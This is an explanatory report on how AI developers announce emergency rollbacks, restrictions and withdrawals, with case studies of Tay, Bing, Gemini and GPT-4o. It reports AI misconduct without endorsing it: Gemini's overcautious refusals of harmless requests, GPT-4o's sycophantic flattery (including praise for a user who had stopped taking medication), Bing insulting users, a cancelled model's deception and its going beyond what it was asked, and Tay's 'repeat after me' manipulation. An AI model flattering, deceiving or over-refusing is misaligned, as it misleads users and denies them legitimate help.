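# How developers should communicate emergency rollbacks and withdrawals of deployed AI models

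## What counts as an emergency rollback or withdrawal?

An emergency intervention is an unscheduled change, restriction or shutdown of an AI model that people are already using, made because the model is causing harm or because a government has ordered it. It can range from adding one sentence to the model's instructions to removing the model from every product that contains it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of launch in 2016, OpenAI replaced a flattering version of GPT-4o with an earlier one in April 2025, and Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 out of use on a government order in June 2026. Developers often act within hours and learn the cause later, so they have to speak to the people affected while they still know very little. What they can usefully say depends first on what they have changed.

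### How developers serve and update a model

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Most users never have a copy of this file, which the developer or a cloud company working with it keeps on servers in data centres. A phone app sends the user's text to those servers and gets text back. Business customers connect their own software through an API (application programming interface), an address to which programs send requests. If the developer puts a new file behind that address, every user's next request goes to the new model without anyone having to install anything.

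The weights are also only one part of what produces an answer. The developer places a system prompt before each conversation, a set of standing instructions that users normally do not see. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes layers of safeguards: refusals trained into the model, separate classifiers that look for abuse, and detection that runs offline. Products add their own settings, such as how long the model reasons before it replies. A developer can change the layers outside the weights in an afternoon without retraining the model.

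Small changes there can have large effects. In spring 2026 users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that it had become worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of them to the models themselves:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, to cut long delays. It reversed this on 7 April.
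- On 26 March it shipped a change to clear old reasoning, once, from sessions that had sat idle for over an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning at every later turn instead, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The fix came on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added limits on the length of answers to the system prompt. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

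Customers who called the same models directly through the API saw none of this.

API customers can protect themselves further by choosing which model name their software calls. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* documentation describes snapshots, which are fixed versions that customers can lock in to keep behaviour consistent. The model behind the name "chat-latest" changes over time. OpenAI updated it on 24 November 2026, will keep updating it regularly, and recommends other models for production use, according to its *Changelog* (2026). People who use the chatbots have less choice. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a forum post, reports one person's count for October 2025 of five announced updates affecting their use of ChatGPT and 92 changes to Claude Code.

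### Why users may not notice

A model's answers vary even when nobody has changed it, because the software normally picks each word with some randomness and the underlying probabilities shift a little with server load and hardware. This variation can hide real faults. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) recounts that when three infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025, the trouble looked at first like normal variation. Anthropic runs Claude on three hardware platforms, which made the service harder to keep consistent. The company had the same difficulty the following spring. It began investigating the Claude Code complaints in early March, but neither its staff's own use nor its tests reproduced the problems at first, partly because each change had affected a different part of the traffic on a different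 schedule.

Developers and hosting companies also make changes without telling anyone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) measured how often. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 API endpoints, asked for one token (a word or part of a word), and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. They flagged a change when those probabilities jumped far outside the endpoint's usual range. They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, and none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints they watched. When they asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two said they could not share details and two did not reply.

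Those 37 are not all emergency interventions, and perhaps none is. The test cannot distinguish a new safety measure from a new graphics card. It does show that a provider can change what its customers get without changing the model's name, and that most customers would have no way to know. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) calls this drift within a single nominal model. The provider considers the endpoint to be serving the same model throughout, so it may sincerely assure customers that nothing has changed and still mislead them.

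A silent fix is an intervention that the developer does not announce. Silent fixes are easy to make, but outsiders are getting better at finding them. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that checking one endpoint hourly with their method costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, while the other methods they compared cost well over $100. A developer that says nothing may still have to explain the fix later, after someone else finds evidence of it.

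### Five kinds of intervention

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives an early, detailed list of what a developer can do once a model is in use. It sorts the options by what the developer restricts: particular users, the frequency of use, capabilities or features, uses, or the whole model. Sorting them by what users still have afterwards is more helpful for deciding what to tell people.

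| Kind | What the developer does | Example | Time to apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Changes something around the model, such as its standing instructions or a filter, and leaves the model in place | OpenAI's new system prompt for GPT-4o, April 2025 | Hours |
| Restriction | Limits how people can use the model | Microsoft's cap on the length of Bing conversations, February 2023 | Minutes to hours, if the control already exists |
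| Feature pause | Switches off one function and keeps the rest running | Google's halt to Gemini's images of people, February 2024 | Hours |
| Rollback | Replaces a model version with an earlier one | OpenAI's return to an earlier GPT-4o, April 2025 | About a day |
| Withdrawal | Removes the model from use altogether, for a time or for good | Anthropic's removal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Hours |

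These times are rough estimates, inferred from single cases and from how the systems work; nobody seems to have collected them systematically. They also leave out the time spent noticing the problem and deciding what to do, which is longer. O'Brien and colleagues report that Microsoft pulled Tay 16 hours after launch and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific writing, three days after launch. Both models were so new that few customers had built anything on them, and the researchers worry that companies will hesitate longer once a model is built into many other products.

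Companies and reporters use "rollback" for almost any reversal, but users are affected differently when a developer restores an earlier model than when it patches the current one. Anthropic kept the same model when it removed the length limits from Claude Code's system prompt, so this report calls that change a patch. The old behaviour may return after a patch wherever the model doesn't follow the new instruction. A rollback gives users a different model with its own older faults, and they may need to redo work they had tuned to the newer version.

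OpenAI used both in April 2025, starting with an overnight patch that an employee announced on social media. The public could inspect the patch only because someone had extracted the hidden system prompt before and after the change. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows that the earlier prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preference.

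The same intervention can also affect people differently. In a scenario that O'Brien and colleagues imagine, a company cuts the number of requests per hour for everyone except approved customers in areas such as emergency services and energy. A notice saying only that the company has limited access would mislead or needlessly alarm a hospital whose access hasn't changed. People also can't tell from an intervention's name how long it will last. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, but its *Model deprecations* now lists both as active.

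### Weights that users have downloaded

All five kinds assume that the developer still controls the servers the model runs on. This assumption fails when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. A downloaded copy runs on its owner's machine without needing a connection to the developer, and the owner can share it with others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this as a reason for delaying his company's open model in 2025, writing that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (The Hans India, *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*). O'Brien and colleagues leave such models out of their framework because restrictions on them are largely unenforceable.

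A notice can still help. The developer can take down the official download, warn people against the affected version, and offer a corrected one or a filter to run alongside it. The notice is probably most useful to hosting companies, since many people use open-weight models through a host's servers rather than running them themselves. Hosts do alter the models they serve. Chauvin and colleagues detected 37 changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. A host that hears of a fault can patch the model or drop it for all its customers at once.

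A notice won't stop someone who wants the faulty version because of its fault, and a detailed notice may tell that person which file to keep. Other developers also need to be notified. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, the weights of one company's model leak, people use the copy to devise attacks on a second company's model, and the second company has to withdraw its product even though its own weights never left its servers.

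### Planned retirements and cancelled releases

Developers routinely retire old models on a schedule. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three for specialised variants, while previews may get as little as two weeks. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. On 23 November 2026, it told customers that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire 60 days later, on 22 January 2027, and named a replacement. Requests to a model fail after its retirement date.

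A sudden withdrawal can produce the same error message as a planned one, but customers don't get weeks to test an alternative first. The notice periods in OpenAI's policy apply "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline", in which case the company promises as much notice as is reasonably possible. Withdrawals under this exception count as emergencies, but the policy doesn't specify how much notice customers will get.

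A release that the developer cancels before launch does not count either. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it was asked to do. The model had never been available to the public, so nobody had to stop using it.

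### Who needs the notice, and for what

People read a notice in order to decide something, and different readers have different decisions in front of them.

- Users must decide whether to go on using the product, and whether to recheck answers they have already acted on.
- Business customers must decide whether to switch to another model or to human staff, how fast, and what to tell their own customers.
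- Regulators must decide whether to investigate, whether the law requires more from the developer, and whether other companies' models share the fault.
- People whom the model has harmed must decide whether to seek help, keep evidence, complain or claim compensation. Some will never have used it, such as a person whom it has defamed or depicted in a fake image.
- The wider public must judge whether the company can handle its own technology, and whether to support stricter rules.

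In O'Brien and colleagues' hourly-limit scenario, the company tells customers by email and through the API portal, arranges a fallback with safety-critical customers who have lost access, and informs government agencies and industry partners. The scenario includes no separate message for people the model has harmed, who are the hardest to reach because the developer may not have their names.

Customers who buy access through a cloud company may also miss the notice. Anthropic emails customers with active deployments on its own API before a retirement, but it advises those on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves rather than rely on an email. They have weeks to do so before a planned retirement, but in an emergency they might first learn of the change when their software stops working.

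### Speed, secrecy and explanation

Every notice involves trade-offs among speed, explanation and secrecy. Speed is how soon people hear that something has happened. Explanation is how much they learn about the cause and the reasons for the decision. Secrecy is how much the developer knows but withholds, for instance because the details would help an attacker. A developer that explains nothing on the first day is not necessarily being secretive, because it may not yet know the cause.

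The sooner a developer announces a rollback, the less it can explain, because diagnosis takes time. Anthropic needed over a week to find and confirm the cause of the Claude Code caching bug, which had got past human and automated code review and several kinds of test. A confident explanation on the first day would have been a guess. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an individual's early-stage proposal from August 2026, puts preserving evidence first, before a preferred explanation becomes the official account.

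A developer can ease the conflict by first announcing the intervention, usually before anyone knows the cause, and later publishing a postmortem that explains what failed, why the developer missed it and what will change. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a page of status notices, follows roughly this pattern. The company first wrote that it was investigating, announced on 12 September that it had found the root causes and would publish a postmortem the following week, and linked to the postmortem on 17 September. This approach does less to ease the conflict between explanation and secrecy, because a detail that helps attackers on the first day may still help them a week later.

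How a developer strikes the balance affects both its legitimacy and people's trust in it. Legitimacy means that the people affected believe the developer had the right to act and acted fairly, even if they dislike the result, while trust means that they are willing to rely on the developer or its model in future. A company can keep its legitimacy but lose trust if a customer accepts that it had to obey a government order and behaved properly, yet moves critical software elsewhere because the same thing could happen again. People may also keep relying on a chatbot because it works well, even though they resent the developer for changing it without telling them.

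The Claude Code episode damaged users' trust in Anthropic and their sense of being treated fairly, at least among those who spoke up. Anthropic published its detailed account on 23 April 2026, after weeks of complaints. Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response to those complaints. Another user thanked Anthropic for the postmortem but withheld trust in the same sentence. Fortune quotes a handful of individuals, so the article cannot show how common either reaction was.

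## What did Microsoft and Google say about Tay, Bing and Gemini?

Microsoft withdrew Tay in 2016 and restricted Bing's chatbot in 2023, and Google paused one of Gemini's functions in 2024. In all three cases, users had already spread examples of the failure online, so a silent fix would not have hidden it. The companies could still choose how to describe the cause, whom to blame and what to promise about a return, and some of their public statements held up much better than others.

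### Tay, March 2016

Microsoft built Tay to talk like a young American woman and to learn to converse from the people who wrote to it. The company aimed the bot at 18- to 24-year-olds on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe, and told them that Tay would get smarter the more they chatted.

- **23 March 2016.** Microsoft launches Tay. Within hours the bot is posting racist and sexist tweets and denying the Holocaust.
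- **24 March.** Microsoft takes Tay offline after about 16 hours, deletes most of the offensive tweets and emails two different statements to reporters.
- **25 March.** Peter Lee, corporate vice president of Microsoft Research, apologises in a blog post.
- **30 March.** Microsoft switches Tay back on by accident, then off again.
- **December 2016.** Microsoft releases a successor called Zo. Tay never returns.

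Users first learned of the withdrawal from Tay's own account, which signed off in character with "c u soon" and a remark about needing sleep. Microsoft told reporters in a short statement that Tay was a machine learning project, that some of its responses were inappropriate, and that the company was making adjustments. Ingram (2016) was quoting the statement in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* by 11:07 that morning, US Eastern time. Snopes (2016) prints a longer version, which adds that the responses reflected the kinds of interactions some people were having with the bot, but Microsoft had not yet accused anyone of an attack.

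Microsoft made the accusation in a second statement, apparently later the same day, which described "a coordinated effort by some users" to abuse Tay's commenting skills. TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline* includes the statement as an update to an earlier story, and eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* (2016) dates it to Thursday, 24 March. Microsoft gave no evidence of the coordination and did not apologize in either statement.

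Lee apologised on Friday, writing that Microsoft was "deeply sorry" for the tweets. He also strengthened the accusation, calling what had happened a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability in Tay. He said the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a critical oversight for this attack, and that it took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". He promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft was confident that it could better anticipate malicious intent.

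The BBC's *Tay* pointed out that Lee did not describe the vulnerability, but reporters worked out much of it themselves. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes how one user tried to get Tay to make an antisemitic remark, but the bot declined to comment on the subject. The user then started a "repeat after me" game, in which Tay repeated whatever came next. Many of the worst tweets followed this pattern. Users also sent pictures of Hitler to a feature that circled a face in a photograph and added a caption. People on the message boards 4chan and 8chan took part, and others joined in when they saw that the tricks worked.

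Microsoft gained little by withholding the method, because users were already sharing it publicly and Tay was offline. The company ran similar bots in China and Japan, and a shared weakness would have been a good reason for silence, but Lee did not give that reason in the parts of the post that reporters quoted. Because Microsoft said so little on the first day, reporters had to guess. Ingram wrote that Microsoft had apparently included no automated filters for slurs and swear words, but sources at the company told BuzzFeed News that Tay had some filters for vulgarity.

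### Blaming attackers while accepting responsibility

Lee's two claims are consistent. Some people did set out to make Tay offensive, but Microsoft had still designed, released and run it. In *Bot authoring is not tool building*, the AI ethicist Joanna Bryson (2016) defended the company's acceptance of responsibility against a colleague who had argued that nobody blames Photoshop for what its users make. She answered that Photoshop is a tool for making things, whereas Microsoft had made Tay itself. If Microsoft had sold a kit for building bots and 4% of customers had built abusive ones, people might condemn those customers, but Tay was a single bot that Microsoft encouraged many people to talk to. Bryson thought the company should have known better, but she praised it for owning the mistake.

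Lee accepted "full responsibility" only for failing to foresee one attack. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, argue that developers' main duty is to expect surprises and limit the harm beforehand, rather than to foresee the particular attack. They write that software that changes in response to its users will always have weaknesses of this sort, because its developers cannot know how it will behave after release. On their view, this uncertainty does not excuse releasing it unprepared.

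They also note that Lee's post left unclear whether the developers had known of the vulnerability before launch, how closely anyone was watching the bot, and whether Microsoft acted because of the tweets or because of the outcry about them. The last point matters for legitimacy, since stopping a harmful bot on seeing the harm is a different decision from leaving it running until people complain.

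Miller and colleagues thought staff should have checked Tay's posts before the public saw them. The AI expert Azeem Azhar had suggested much the same in Ingram's article, along with a list of banned terms and a narrower range of replies. Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets in about 16 hours, or roughly 100 a minute, so Microsoft would have had to slow it down a great deal for staff to keep up. Azhar accepted that tradeoff, but Microsoft had chosen speed and openness. To accept responsibility more fully, Microsoft would have had to acknowledge that it chose to let strangers shape the bot in public with nobody approving its posts.

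Journalists mostly repeated what Microsoft said about the attackers. Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé (2019), in *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture*, collected 56 news stories about Tay from Spanish- and English-language outlets and had three people code each one. They found that 40% of the stories presented Twitter users as responsible and 17% presented Microsoft as responsible. A third described Tay as a human being or a "baby robot" that abusers had harmed, while only 12% treated the women and the ethnic and religious groups it had insulted as the victims. Ingram reports that one target, the game developer Zoe Quinn, posted a screenshot of a tweet in which Tay called Quinn a whore.

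The researchers conclude that the press adopted Microsoft's version of events. Their figures are consistent with this but can't prove that Lee's wording produced the coverage, because a story about internet trolls corrupting a chatbot would attract journalists anyway. Their own position on blame is roughly Lee's with corrections. They hold that users answer for the messages they sent and that responsibility for the bot's behaviour is widely shared, but that only the company has to account for what the bot did.

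Tay came back online five days after Lee set his condition for its return. According to The Star's *Microsoft's artificial intelligence 'chatbot' messes up again on Twitter* (2016), it sent hundreds of users the same tweet, "You are too fast, please take a rest", and posted another about smoking marijuana in front of the police. Meyer's *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously* (2016) reports that the repeated message went out several times a second and filled the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft said the same day that it had inadvertently activated Tay during testing, and that the bot remained offline while the company made adjustments. The explanation was plausible, but it also revealed that staff were testing repairs in a way that could reach the live account, so the promise of a careful return depended on nobody making a mistake.

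Microsoft didn't announce that it had given up on Tay. In October 2016 its director of conversational computing told VentureBeat that Tay had been a learning experience and that the company would keep pushing the limits of such bots. Whatever adjustments Microsoft had been making to Tay, in December it released a different bot, Zo, on Kik. Zo had a much cruder safeguard, a refusal to discuss politics. Its reply to one user was that people say awful things when they talk politics (Fortune, 2016), and it would not tell VentureBeat how many representatives sit in Congress.

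Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later took a broader view than Lee. Shepherd's *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO* quotes him as saying that designers must be able to foresee such attacks and that keeping an AI's behaviour in order "is our accountability".

### Bing, February 2023

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft opened a preview of a chatbot, built with OpenAI, inside its Bing search engine. Users soon published conversations in which it argued with and insulted them. It told the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife, in a conversation that the technology writer M.G. Siegler recalls as defining the product. Microsoft restricted the chatbot, then loosened the restriction, and explained its decisions in a series of blog posts.

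| Date in 2023 | What Microsoft changed | What it told users |
|---|---|---|
| By 16 February | No limit on chats yet | Sessions of 15 or more questions can go wrong, but most people won't meet the problem |
| 17 February | At most 5 turns per session and 50 per day | Very long sessions confuse the model, and most people find their answer within 5 turns |
| About 22 February | 6 turns per session and 60 per day | Many users want longer chats, and the daily limit should soon reach 100 |
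| The following week | Still 6 turns per session, now with a visible counter and a choice of tones | Microsoft intends to raise the limits |

The first post, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, reviewed the first week, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft* (2023) covered it by the morning of 16 February. Microsoft began by reporting that 71% of users had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs up. Further down, between remarks on sports scores and requests for new features, it said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into responses "not necessarily helpful or in line with our designed tone".

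Microsoft said that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the person writing to it. Both explanations are plausible, and they would reinforce each other. A chatbot produces each reply by reading the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so after a dozen hostile exchanges most of what it reads is hostile.

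This account was early and specific, and it was more informative about the mechanism than Lee's post about Tay, but its description of the harm was much weaker. Someone who had read only this post would have expected a chatbot that rambled, not one that abused its users. The 71% doesn't help to judge the problem, because it concerns ratings of answers in general, and Microsoft gave no separate figure for long chats. Microsoft also said that the bad behaviour took a lot of prompting, so most readers wouldn't run into it, but within days it limited everyone's conversations.

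Microsoft announced the cap in *The new Bing & Edge*, an update on chat. It defined a turn as one question and one reply, and told users to clear the conversation after five turns by clicking a broom icon. Bing's bad behaviour built up within a session, so clearing the session removed the text the model was reacting to. Shorter conversations would not have been enough for Tay, which could carry what it learned from one user into its replies to the next.

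Microsoft justified the cap by reporting that the vast majority of users found what they were looking for within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The first claim is relevant, though Microsoft gave no number. The second is barely relevant, because the cap ended conversations at five turns, and 50 messages make 25 turns if questions and replies count separately. The people who lost most were those having conversations of 6 to 24 turns, and neither claim shows how many of them there were.

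Microsoft also did not explain why it limited Bing chats to five turns when it had reported problems starting at about 15 questions. A wide margin makes sense in an emergency, especially if some users could trigger them sooner. Microsoft could have told users this in one more sentence, and added that the limit was provisional.

About five days after imposing the cap, Microsoft acknowledged in its *The new Bing and Edge* post on increasing the limits that many people wanted longer chats back. It raised the limit by one turn per session, announced its next step, and promised that ordinary searches would stop counting against the daily total. The following week, Microsoft added the counter so that people could see the cut-off coming. At the end of a list of improvements, it also reported a patch to behaviour that had made replies seem defensive or adversarial.

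Telling users the current limit, the next limit and the intention behind both was probably the best part of the sequence. People who disliked the restriction could at least see that it was temporary and follow the changes to it.

Commentators and Microsoft disagree about how much the episode hurt Bing. Siegler thinks Microsoft pulled the chatbot back "and never recovered". About a month after launch, Microsoft's *The New Bing and Edge* progress report announced that Bing had passed 100 million daily active users. That total covers the whole search engine, and Microsoft attributed only a little of the growth to the million or more people in the preview, so it can't show whether people trusted the chatbot. Siegler's verdict also has a weakness, because he thinks that Bing was clunky and that Microsoft missed its chance when ChatGPT came out, and either could explain a poor result without the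 cap.

### The earlier complaints from India

In the post that raised the limits, Microsoft wrote that long and intricate chats were "not something we would typically find with internal testing", and that it was testing in the open precisely to find such unusual cases. By then, reporters had found a three-month-old complaint.

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, wrote on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney. According to Fortune (2023), it had told the user "you are irrelevant and doomed". In another forum excerpt quoted by The Star (2023), the bot was asked how to give feedback about its performance and reportedly answered that it did not learn or change from feedback and that it was perfect and superior. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, recognised the same arguing and gaslighting that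 users of the new Bing were reporting. Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic but noted that they closely resembled Bing's later ones.

Microsoft confirmed part of the story when reporters asked. A spokesperson told The Verge that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature based on earlier models, which the company had begun testing in India in late 2020, and that what it learned there had helped inform the new Bing. Microsoft's statement to Digital Trends said testing began "more than a year ago" and, in the sentence the site quotes, did not mention India. Microsoft did not address the complaint in either statement. The Star reported that Microsoft had spent months tuning its models to fix aggressive or disturbing responses dating back to November.

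Microsoft's sentence about internal testing may still have been true. Gupta was a member of the public, so the Indian trial may not count as internal, and it used earlier models. One forum post is also not enough to establish how long the conversations were or who at Microsoft read about them. But the sentence suggested that the preview had uncovered something new, and if The Star is right, people at the company had been working on that kind of behaviour since the previous autumn. The three February posts about the long chats do not mention the earlier trial.

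Microsoft could have admitted in one sentence that an earlier version had behaved similarly and that it had believed the problem was under control. This would have caused it some embarrassment. Instead, users heard about the trial from journalists in the same week that the company was asking for their patience. Checking the complaint today requires an archived copy, because Microsoft's forum was no longer online when Willison looked again in July 2025.

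In May, Microsoft (2023) stood by its general approach, calling learning from a public preview critical to Bing's success. Lee had made a similar argument for Tay, in a passage reprinted by the teaching site Ethics Unwrapped, saying that Microsoft expected the bot to improve through more interaction with the public. Real users do find faults that testers miss, but the argument is much weaker when some of those users have already reported the fault.

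### Gemini, February 2024

Google's case turned on a question that neither Tay nor Bing had raised so sharply, whether the company had meant to do it.

- **Early February 2024.** Google adds image generation, including images of people, to its Gemini app.
- **22 February.** After a wave of criticism, Google pauses images of people and says that it will release an improved version soon.
- **23 February.** Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, publishes an explanation.
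- **27 February.** Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, writes to staff.
- **28 August.** Google announces that images of people will return.

Users had posted pictures in which Gemini drew a female Pope, Black founders of the United States and a dark-skinned Nazi-era German soldier. NPR's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* reports that the tool also often refused to make images of white people. Conservative commentators and others accused Google of bias against white people.

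Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave two causes for Gemini's errors. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because its users come from all over the world and someone who asks for a picture of football players may not want them all to share one ethnicity. This tuning produced false historical pictures because it failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as those for a specific type of person or a historical scene. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

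Raghavan's explanation is very good for one written in a day. It separates two symptoms that critics had treated as one and connects each to something Google had done. He apologised without blaming users, although many had been looking for absurd results. He said what Google had turned off, promised extensive testing before turning it back on, and gave no date for its return.

The reassurances are the weaker part of the post. Raghavan reminded readers that Gemini would make mistakes and that hallucinations, the false statements language models produce, are a known problem with all such systems. But by his own account, the false historical pictures came from tuning that Google had chosen, and better tuning could have prevented them. Mentioning hallucinations made a design error look more like bad luck. He also wrote that the model had grown more cautious "over time" without saying what had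 changed it. Models usually become more cautious only when somebody changes their training, instructions or filters.

Pichai's memo to staff, which NPR reviewed, conceded more to employees than Raghavan's public post had conceded to users four days earlier. Pichai wrote that some of Gemini's responses had offended users and "shown bias", and called this completely unacceptable. In the passages NPR quotes, he did not say whom the responses were biased against. Raghavan had called the results inaccurate, offensive, embarrassing and wrong, but had not used the word bias. Pichai also promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing, including red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. The memo became public at once, so anyone could compare it with the post.

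Raghavan explained much of how Gemini came to produce the pictures. Google had deliberately tuned it for variety, so they weren't a random fault, and the company said it hadn't wanted Gemini to refuse images of any group. This didn't settle the argument about motive, because both sides could accept every technical statement in the explanation. People who trusted Google saw the tuning as a reasonable attempt to serve a worldwide public and to correct for training images that, as researchers quoted by NPR point out, show mostly white people. Those who distrusted the company took it as proof of a political preference and were surprised only that the preference had become so visible.

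More detail of the same kind would not have persuaded either group, but evidence about how Google made the decision might have. That evidence would include the instructions Google gave the system, the results of tests before launch, and any warnings from staff and what managers did about them. It could have shown whether testers had never tried historical scenes, which would make carelessness the better explanation, or had reported the false pictures and managers had launched anyway, which would be harder for Google to explain. Raghavan's post includes none of this evidence. A developer may have good reasons to keep such records private, but it is then asking the public to trust its account of its intentions, and in this dispute the people Google most needed to convince were the least likely to do so.

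The argument had also spread beyond pictures. Elon Musk shared a screenshot in which Gemini, asked whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, responded that it was difficult to say. When NPR tried the question, the response held Stalin responsible for millions of deaths, and NPR concluded that the answer appeared to have been fixed. NPR's story mentions no announcement of a change from Google. Quietly fixing the answer would not have reassured critics who thought the pictures were one sign of a wider slant.

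The clearest mistake was Google's forecast of a quick return. In its first notice, Google promised an improved version soon, and Pichai told staff that the relaunch would come within weeks. Only Raghavan had made the return depend on testing and left the date open. Google took just over six months. In a blog post on 28 August, it announced that Gemini would again generate images of people, using a new image model, Imagen 3, starting with an early version for paying subscribers in English. Gemini would still refuse to generate photorealistic images of identifiable people, any images of minors, and very gory, violent or sexual scenes.

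Those exclusions mostly concern the older dangers Raghavan had listed in February, which were violent and sexual pictures and depictions of real people. They have little to do with the fault that caused the pause. Releasing the feature to a smaller group first was sensible after such a public failure. Google could have said in February that the feature would return in stages, even without knowing when the first stage would begin.

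### The three cases compared

The times to act in the table are counted from launch because neither company published when its staff first noticed the problem. They therefore include days when the product was working acceptably or nobody had complained, which may make Google look slower than it was.

| | Tay (withdrawal) | Bing (restriction) | Gemini (feature pause) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to act | About 16 hours after launch | 10 days after launch | About three weeks after launch |
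| Time to explain | Brief statements the same day, a signed post the next | At least a day before the cap | The day after the pause |
| Cause given | Users exploited a vulnerability, which Microsoft did not describe | Long chats confused the model, and it copied users' tone | Tuning for variety ignored context, and the model grew too cautious |
| Blame assigned | To the attackers, and to Microsoft for not foreseeing them | To nobody directly, though users had "provoked" the model | To Google |
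| Forecast of return | When Microsoft was confident it could anticipate malicious intent | Longer chats, in announced steps | "Soon", then "in the coming weeks" |
| Actual return | Never, apart from the accident on 30 March | One more turn per session after about five days, with the limit still at six the week after | Announced after just over six months, in stages |

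## How did OpenAI explain the sycophancy rollback?

In 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users and agree with almost anything they wrote. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to please users at the expense of the truth or of their interests. OpenAI patched the model, rolled it back, and explained what had happened in a short post on 29 April and a long postmortem on 2 May. It also published what its testers had found before the problem emerged, which Google never did after Gemini drew false historical pictures the year before.

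### From release to postmortem

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI staff gave some of the others on social media.

- **Thursday 24 April 2025.** OpenAI starts releasing the update and finishes the next day.
- **Friday 25 April.** Sam Altman writes on X that the update has "improved both intelligence and personality". According to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.’ Here’s why* (2025), he also agrees with a user who finds the model "very yes-man like lately", and says he will fix it.
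- **Sunday 27 April.** After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concludes that the model is not behaving as it expected. Altman calls its personality "too sycophant-y and annoying" and promises fixes that day and that week. Late at night OpenAI patches the system prompt.
- **Monday 28 April.** OpenAI begins a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours.
- **Tuesday 29 April.** The earlier version reaches free users first. Late that night OpenAI publishes its first post.
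- **Friday 2 May.** OpenAI publishes the postmortem.

Until Tuesday night, people could learn what had happened only from OpenAI employees' posts on X. In a Sunday message that Fortune printed in full, Altman promised that the company would share what it learned "at some point" and added that the episode had been interesting. That tone suited a chatbot gushing over silly business plans, but not some of the other conversations users were posting. In one that Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully".

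The employees' early explanations also differed from the official one. Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. In both of its posts, OpenAI blamed the training. The system message and the training may both have contributed, but OpenAI didn't say in either post how much each had. Someone who read only McLaughlin's explanation would have thought that Sunday's patch had fixed the problem.

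### How the training went wrong

OpenAI described its training method in the postmortem, and the failure is easier to follow in steps.

1. OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from a very large amount of text, and trains it further on good answers written by people or by other models.
2. It gives the model a prompt and has it write several responses.
3. It scores each response with a set of reward signals, which are ratings for such things as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Some signals count for more than others.
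4. It adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and repeats the process.

The April update added a reward signal built from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is useful because a thumbs-down often marks a real mistake, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

OpenAI reported that the changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Invented numbers can show how this affects training. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher overall, by 0.77 to 0.63. If its share falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though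 the main signal's scores haven't changed.

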